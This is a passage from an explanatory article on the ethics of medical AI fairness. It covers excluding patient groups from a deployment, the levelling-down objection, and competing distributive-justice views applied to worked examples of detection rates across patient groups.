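A temporary exclusion may become permanent. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this for very small groups because they consider an unsafe prediction more dangerous than exclusion. For larger groups, they argue that developers should keep collecting data even when the cost per patient is high, and that the more disadvantaged the group, the higher the cost that is justified. The number of excluded groups could also grow. The breast cancer tool might have to leave out trans women and very young women as well as men, and a hospital would then have to manage several small excluded groups.

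Selective deployment may also weaken the incentive to collect data, because a company can sell to the majority and promise the rest a later version. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to check that the exclusion has a scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan to end it, with public funding where needed. An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration was willing to let studies of skin-lesion devices go ahead without every skin type, but feared that companies would then lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned patients.

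In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors who are not dermatologists assess suspicious lesions. Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* reports that the manufacturer must run further tests in groups with few melanomas in the original studies. The device is available for all skin types, but according to its labelling, in Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), there is less melanoma data for patients with darker skin, and doctors should base referrals for these patients mainly on clinical concern.

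NICE's condition is stricter, since services may use DERM only while they generate the required evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2026) includes DERM's accuracy in people with black or brown skin in that evidence. Using DERM on these patients alongside a clinician also produces the missing data, which excluding them completely would not.

Exclusion can be insulting, particularly to people whom medicine has mistreated. Vandersluis and Savulescu think that being open about the reasons protects patients' dignity, and that waiting for a proven version may reassure communities that distrust medical research. Patients may also mind being left out less than this objection assumes, since the lay members of the NICE committee preferred a face-to-face assessment to an automated one.

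The most serious objection to the argument is that ordinary care for the excluded group may get worse, which Vandersluis and Savulescu assume will not happen. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, writes that human expertise may decline over time as algorithms take over, while small excluded groups, such as people with rare diseases, will still depend on it. She argues that selective deployment is ethical only if health services preserve that expertise. In the clinic with dermatologists, leaving group B out helps because ordinary care finds 15 of its cancers and the model finds 12. If the dermatologists lost so much skill or time that they found only 11, leaving group B out would harm it.

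A tool that handles routine cases could also help the excluded group, because specialists may have more time for everyone else. NICE's assessors estimated that DERM could halve the number of eligible lesions that dermatologists see on the urgent pathway, but the committee was not sure that this would free up capacity overall. A hospital that leaves a group out therefore has to keep measuring how that group fares under ordinary care, although the model's performance reports will no longer include it.

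## Ethical arguments over lower accuracy for a patient group

Many of the methods described so far make predictions worse for some patients to narrow a gap between groups, and a few make them worse for everyone. Whether a hospital may accept worse predictions depends on why the gap matters, which philosophers have debated for decades, mostly without medicine in mind.

### Is equality better if it helps no one?

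In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1991) distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it is unjust, usually because someone acted wrongly in causing it or leaving it in place.

Parfit's levelling-down objection is to the telic view. If a government blinded everyone who can see, without helping anyone who is blind, people would be more equal. A telic egalitarian has to accept that the change is better in one respect, even though it is better for nobody. Most people find that conclusion unacceptable. A hospital does something similar if it closes the gap between two patient groups by finding fewer cases in the better-served group and no more in the other.

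Moderate egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down always makes things worse overall. A small fairness penalty is similar, because the gap between groups counts but does not outweigh everything else. In the example with five invented models, training rewarded errors in the better-served group only when λ was above 0.8. Parfit (2012) thought the moderate reply was not enough, because a moral theory must also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. In his view, sighted people losing their sight does not make an outcome better in any way.

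Larry Temkin defends egalitarianism in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He argues that the objection depends on the assumption that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. His counterexample is an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints, which seems bad even if nobody would be better off under a different arrangement. But he does not conclude that anyone should blind the sighted, because other values outweigh equality in that case. So even if his defence succeeds, it gives a hospital little reason to choose levelling down.

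### What each view would choose

The hypothetical hospital described earlier has 100 sick patients in each of two groups, and its model finds 80 of the sick patients in group A and 60 in group B. Suppose the hospital can move to 60/60, 70/70, 80/80 or 80/65, where the first number is for group A. Assume for now that finding a case always does the same amount of good and that false alarms do no harm.

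Strict egalitarians care only about the gap between people, while utilitarians care only about the total benefit. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Parfit (1997) discusses an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Nagel judged it more urgent to help the second child, even if the benefit is smaller. Prioritarians do not need to compare the children to conclude this, so they see no value in making the first child worse off just to narrow the gap.

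Supporters of maximin want the worst-off group to do as well as possible. The idea is close to John Rawls's difference principle, which *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning* suggests as a possible constraint on models that otherwise maximise clinical benefit. Supporters of sufficiency, such as Harry Frankfurt, think what matters is that everyone has enough. The table also includes a rule that no group may do worse than at the starting point of 80/60.

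| View | How it orders the four options |
|---|---|
| Strict equality | 60/60, 70/70 and 80/80 are equally good; 80/65 is worst |
| Largest total | 80/80, then 80/65, 70/70 and 60/60 |
| Priority | 80/80 is best and 60/60 worst; the order of the other two depends on the weights |
| Maximin | 80/80, then 70/70, 80/65 and 60/60 |
| Sufficiency, with a minimum of 65 | 60/60 is unacceptable; the others are acceptable |
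| No group may lose | 80/80 and 80/65 are acceptable; the others are not |

Everyone can accept a model that finds 80% of cases in both group A and group B (80/80). If the hospital cannot achieve that, the hard choice is between 70/70 and 80/65. For every 100 cases in each group, 70/70 finds ten fewer in A and five more in B than 80/65 does, so a prioritarian prefers it only if finding a case in B counts more than twice as much as finding one in A. A supporter of sufficiency would accept even 60/60 if the minimum were 60%, and would reject 80/65 if the minimum were 70%, so most of the disagreement is then about where to set the minimum.

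These rankings treat each group as if it were a person. Prioritarians usually care about individuals, and a patient in group A whose cancer goes undetected may be just as badly off as one in group B. Across both groups, 55 patients have undetected cancer under 80/65 and 60 under 70/70. A prioritarian who counts individuals would therefore choose 80/65, unless B's patients are worse off in other ways, such as being poorer or having more advanced disease.

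The rankings also change if false alarms do harm. If treatment is worthwhile only above a risk of 20%, lowering B's threshold to find 80 of its cases cuts the group's net benefit from 45 to 20 per 1,000 patients, as calculated earlier. Judged by net benefit under maximin, 80/80 ranks last and 60/60 first, although keeping the original thresholds would serve B equally well without harming A.

### Which group bears the cost

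If the hospital could close its gap only by moving to 55/55, strict egalitarians would approve, but utilitarians, prioritarians and supporters of maximin would object because both groups would do worse. Some fairness methods have had this kind of result. FairPrune lowered diagnostic scores for both the worse-served and the better-served groups, and the strongest equal opportunity penalty in the Stanford readmission model lowered the AUC of every age group. A supporter of sufficiency might not object if 55 is above the minimum, which is a weakness of that view when held on its own.

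The agreement covers only losses to the worst-off group that achieve nothing except a smaller gap. A utilitarian would accept 90/55 in place of 80/60 because A gains more cases than B loses. A prioritarian might also accept it if the extra weight on B's cases is modest, but supporters of maximin would reject it.

The same people divide differently when accuracy falls for the better-served group. Finding 70 cases in each group instead of 80 in A and 60 in B leaves the total at 140, so utilitarians are indifferent if false alarms are harmless. Prioritarians who give extra weight to group B approve, as do supporters of maximin. Those who think no group may be made worse off object on behalf of the ten patients in A whose disease the hospital would otherwise have found.

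### Minimum levels instead of equal ones

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that developers have adopted strict egalitarianism by default. Most fairness methods measure success by the size of the gap between groups, and few developers report whether they closed it by helping or by harming people. In lung cancer screening, one of their examples, a model can meet a requirement for similar miss rates across groups by missing cancers it could have found, and the patients with those cancers lose the chance of early treatment.

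They also argue that levelling down damages relations between people, through stigma, a loss of solidarity and a failure to show equal concern, and that it wastes an opportunity for substantive equality, meaning a real improvement for the disadvantaged group. These arguments matter because they do not depend on the outcome for group A. A hospital that responds to complaints from group B by finding fewer cancers in group A has not addressed those complaints.

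Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint. The developer sets the lowest acceptable value of a statistic, such as the share of cases found, and looks for the best-performing model in which every group reaches it. With a minimum of 70%, the hypothetical hospital would leave group A's threshold alone, still finding 80% of its cases, and lower group B's until it found 70%, which would add 60 false alarms in B. Finding fewer cases in A does not help meet this constraint, whereas a constraint on the gap can be met equally well by a fall in A or a rise in B.

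If a model must find a minimum share of cases, a hospital can always meet that requirement by flagging more people, since flagging everyone would find every case. A developer therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, or a check that the group's net benefit has risen.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" could mean keeping any of several quantities above a minimum, such as the share of cases found, the accuracy of a positive result, or patients' health. The paper also warns that changing the quantity does not by itself prevent levelling down. For example, a requirement that equal shares of each group be above some level of well-being can be met by lowering the share in every group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also describes cases where constraints meant to increase fairness make some groups significantly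 worse off.

Requiring a minimum level of accuracy for each patient group leaves open who sets the minimum and on what grounds. In medicine, an obvious choice is the standard of care, meaning the results patients would get without the model. But ordinary care may also serve one group badly, and a model that only matches it would preserve the difference.

### The duty not to harm

Doctors have a duty not to harm patients and to act in their interest, which gives medicine reasons against levelling down that do not apply to a lender or an employer. A doctor would struggle to justify a missed cancer by telling the patient that the hospital had made its software less accurate for their group to match its performance in another. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls levelling down "particularly questionable" in medicine and says that this rules out many popular methods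 for reducing bias. It recommends finding the cause of a performance gap and choosing a remedy that addresses it, such as better outcome records, additional measurements, or separate models where the same features imply different risks in different groups.

The doctor's duty to an individual patient does not settle which model the hospital should buy, because that decision affects patients in both groups. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) describes a test for such policies proposed by the philosopher Gabriele Badano. A policy should follow principles that nobody could reject if everyone were trying to find principles that others could accept too. Badano wants to stop policy makers from considering only the total benefit across people.

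Patients in group A could reasonably reject a move from 80/60 to 60/60, because nobody gains from their loss. Reasonable rejection is a less useful test for 70/70, because ten patients in A have a complaint against 70/70 that is as serious as the complaint ten patients in B have against 80/60.

Whether a model breaches the duty not to harm also depends on the care it replaces. Suppose a hospital uses no model, and ordinary care finds 50 cases in each group. Introducing a model that finds 70 in each makes nobody worse off, although another model could have found 80 in group A and 60 in group B. Ten patients in A miss a benefit, but it is less clear that the hospital has harmed them. If the hospital already uses the 80/60 model and switches to the 70/70 one, those ten lose a benefit they had. People who think that harming is worse than failing to help may therefore judge the 70/70 model differently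 depending on whether the hospital already uses the 80/60 model.

### Positive-sum fairness

Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, turn the duty not to harm into a way of comparing models. For each candidate model, the developer calculates the change from a baseline in overall performance and in performance for the group that gained least (or lost most). The best candidate has the best trade-off between the two changes. A developer who wants a guarantee against harm can require that neither change be negative. A wider performance gap between groups is then acceptable if no group has lost.

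Researchers at Lunit, a South Korean medical AI company, trained four networks on 237,972 chest X-rays and tested them on 3,403, with patients in five racial groups. The first network, the baseline, used only the image. The second also received the patient's race as an input, the third was trained to predict race along with the findings, and the fourth was trained to make race hard to predict from its internal features.

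For lung lesions, the network that received race had a higher AUC than the baseline overall and in every group, but the gap between groups widened. The network trained to ignore race narrowed the gap but lowered AUC in at least one group. A developer who looked only at the gap would have chosen the worse network for those patients. The network trained to predict race showed no consistent pattern across the four findings examined.

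The second number is sensitive to noise. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the baseline for all five groups. In a finite test set, each group's measured AUC is about equally likely to rise or fall, so if the groups vary independently, the chance that at least one falls is about 97%. The network that received race therefore passed a demanding test for lung lesions, but the failure of the network trained to ignore race is weaker evidence that it harmed a group. Belhadj and colleagues left out groups with fewer than five positive or five negative cases, but an AUC based on only five cases of either kind is still very uncertain.

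Positive-sum fairness also allows every improvement to go to the group that is already better served, as in a move from 80/60 to 95/60. Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may favour large, well-represented groups because those have the most effect on overall performance, and they recommend using it alongside other measures. Positive-sum fairness combines the every-group and average standards, so it shows whether a change makes any group worse off but not whether the baseline was fair.

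### Which differences matter

The practical framework by Hoche and colleagues is for developers who have found a gap and must decide whether to act. It rejects fixed numerical limits and instead gives four considerations:

- whether the difference is statistically significant;
- how large it is, since a tiny difference can be significant without disadvantaging anyone noticeably;
- how many patients it affects and how dangerous the errors are;
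- how common the condition is in the group.

Hoche and colleagues apply the same considerations to gaps that favour disadvantaged patients. They also hold that a gap is not unfair if it reflects biology, for instance when an outcome is inherently harder to predict in some patients. Developers should still document such a gap so that clinicians know where the model is less accurate.

In their intensive care model, the gap between the sexes was significant but small. For the same number of circulatory failures, the model missed 23 more per 1,000 men than per 1,000 women. They thought this could be acceptable, but others may disagree, because undetected circulatory failure can be fatal. The framework sets no numerical limits, so those who apply it must judge whether such a gap is acceptable.

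The number of patients affected is the most contentious consideration. Hoche and colleagues argue that if a hospital will see very few patients from the worse-served group, correcting the model may do more harm than good overall. They would instead document the problem and restrict the model's use. Their argument relies on adding up benefits across patients. A prioritarian would object that a patient's claim to accurate care is no weaker because few others share it. Restricting use partly answers this objection because it protects the small group from bad predictions, provided ordinary care is good enough.

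Developers who decide to act then choose a goal, such as an egalitarian one, which minimises the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, or a maximin one, which does as much as possible for the worst-served group. Hoche and colleagues favour maximin when the worst-served group is large or faces greater danger from errors. They also describe maximin as a minimum standard that every group must meet, although that standard is closer to sufficiency.

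The correction for neurological patients described earlier shows how the goals can differ. It reduced the largest difference between groups in the share of circulatory failures detected, from 0.346 to 0.185, but a small loss for respiratory patients left the groups' scores slightly more spread out. An egalitarian who measures the spread would consider this result slightly worse, while a supporter of maximin would consider it a clear success. Recalibrating the scores for each group and training separate models had not helped the neurological patients at all.

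Hoche and colleagues do not automatically prioritize fairness or accuracy when a fairness correction lowers performance. They recommend the technique that lowers it least, unless that technique affects patients for whom even a small drop is dangerous.

### Accuracy measured against biased records

Some people defend fairness constraints by questioning whether the lost accuracy was real. Measured accuracy is a model's agreement with patient records, which may be wrong more often for one group.

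In the earlier example of biased records, 100 people in group B have a disease, but doctors recorded only 60 of them. One model finds 48 of the recorded cases and none of the others. Another finds 45 of the recorded cases and 30 of the people whom the doctors overlooked. Judged against the records, the second model misses three more cases and raises 30 more false alarms, but it actually finds 75 sick people instead of 48. A developer who rejected it to protect group B's measured accuracy would harm group B.

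If the records are wrong, a measured loss of accuracy may not be a loss to patients. This is a strong reason to distrust measured losses, but it doesn't justify a hospital imposing real ones. A fairness constraint also doesn't identify which patients the doctors overlooked, so it may raise the scores of the wrong people. Choosing a better outcome measure addresses the problem directly, as when researchers replaced the cost of care with a measure of illness. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*, Nigam Shah, a co-author of the 2020 study of fairness penalties, calls it "wishful thinking" to expect that correcting a model's estimates will correct the way a hospital distributes help.

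If no better measure of illness is available, requiring equal rates of positive predictions may be the best option when there is good independent evidence that two groups are equally ill and that doctors undercount illness in one of them. The hospital then accepts lower accuracy against its records because it has a specific reason to believe they are wrong.

### Scarce beds, scans and organs

The levelling-down objection assumes that a loss for group A does nothing for group B. This assumption often fails in hospitals, because a bed or scan given to one patient is not available to another.

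Suppose the hypothetical hospital can treat only 280 people, the number it treats at 80/60, so it can help group B only by treating fewer people in group A. If the threshold that finds 65 of B's cases raises 85 false alarms there, the hospital could find about 67 cases in each group with the same 280 places. Finding about 13 fewer cases in A would let it find about seven more in B. The total would fall because the model is less accurate in B.

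At 60/60, by contrast, the hospital treats 210 people and leaves 70 places empty. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down that limited resources require from levelling down that results from how a method enforces fairness, which can change how many people the model selects overall. Scarcity may justify the first kind of loss, but it cannot justify leaving places empty.

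An earlier kidney transplant policy in the United States aimed to gain as many years of healthy life as possible from each donated kidney, so it gave great weight to matching the tissue of donor and recipient. Most donors were white, and tissue types differ between populations, so people of colour received fewer transplants, although the rules did not consider race. A reformed policy gave less weight to matching, which according to Heinrichs reduced the total health benefit but made access more equal. Utilitarians would have kept the old policy, while egalitarians can defend the new one without approving of levelling down, because other patients received the kidneys.

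When capacity is fixed, a rule that no group may lose gives no guidance, since any change that helps one group takes something from another. The rule then protects whatever allocation existed first. Its defenders can reply that a health service can sometimes remove the conflict by paying for more capacity, and that a loss to one group must bring a corresponding gain to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might be justifiable for scarce goods, but find that developers do not do the measurement and reporting needed to show that it is.

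### Past injustice

The better-served group may owe its advantage to past injustice. If hospitals collected good data on that group and neglected other patients, the group has no special claim to keep the benefit. This argument fits the view of deontic egalitarians, who object to inequality only when it is unjust.

Heinrichs uses NarxCare, an American system for detecting prescription drug misuse, to show how a rule that ignores group membership can perpetuate disadvantage. The system treated seeing several doctors, travelling long distances to get drugs and paying in cash as suspicious. When doctors began to consult it before prescribing painkillers, it worked against patients who lived far from specialists, needed several of them, or could not afford insurance. Heinrichs concludes that fair procedures are not enough, and that health services should use algorithms to measure how their rules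 affect each group.

The main reply comes from Parfit's account of the deontic view, in which a person can believe that the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others but no claim to have others lowered to theirs. The patients in group A who would go undiagnosed are also rarely the people who committed the injustice, and some of them are poor or badly served in other ways.

This reply does not fully protect group A, because collecting better data on group B takes money and staff time that could have gone to A's patients. If B has a claim to better care, a hospital may have to spend less on improving A's predictions for a while. That is easier to defend than making A's existing predictions worse, because the resources go to group B, which has the claim.

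### Trust

Patients may also avoid a hospital whose model serves them worse than it serves others. Shah thinks people are most upset when an institution treats them differently because of an algorithm. Suppose groups A and B have 100 cases each, and a tenth of group B's patients stay away after learning that the model finds 80% of cases in group A and 60% in theirs. The hospital then finds 54 of B's cases. If equal detection rates would bring those patients back, moving to 70% for both groups raises the total from 134 to 140, with B gaining 16 cases and A losing ten. Even 60% for both would help B, by six cases, but A would lose 20.

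If equal accuracy led more of group B's patients to trust the hospital and come in, it would improve health, so a utilitarian could support it too. But the argument depends on how patients behave. They might not know the model's error rates, or might care more about waiting times and how staff treat them. Some patients in both groups might trust the hospital less if they learned that it had deliberately made a model less accurate. A hospital that lowers accuracy for group A to build trust should be able to show that more of group B's patients are coming in.
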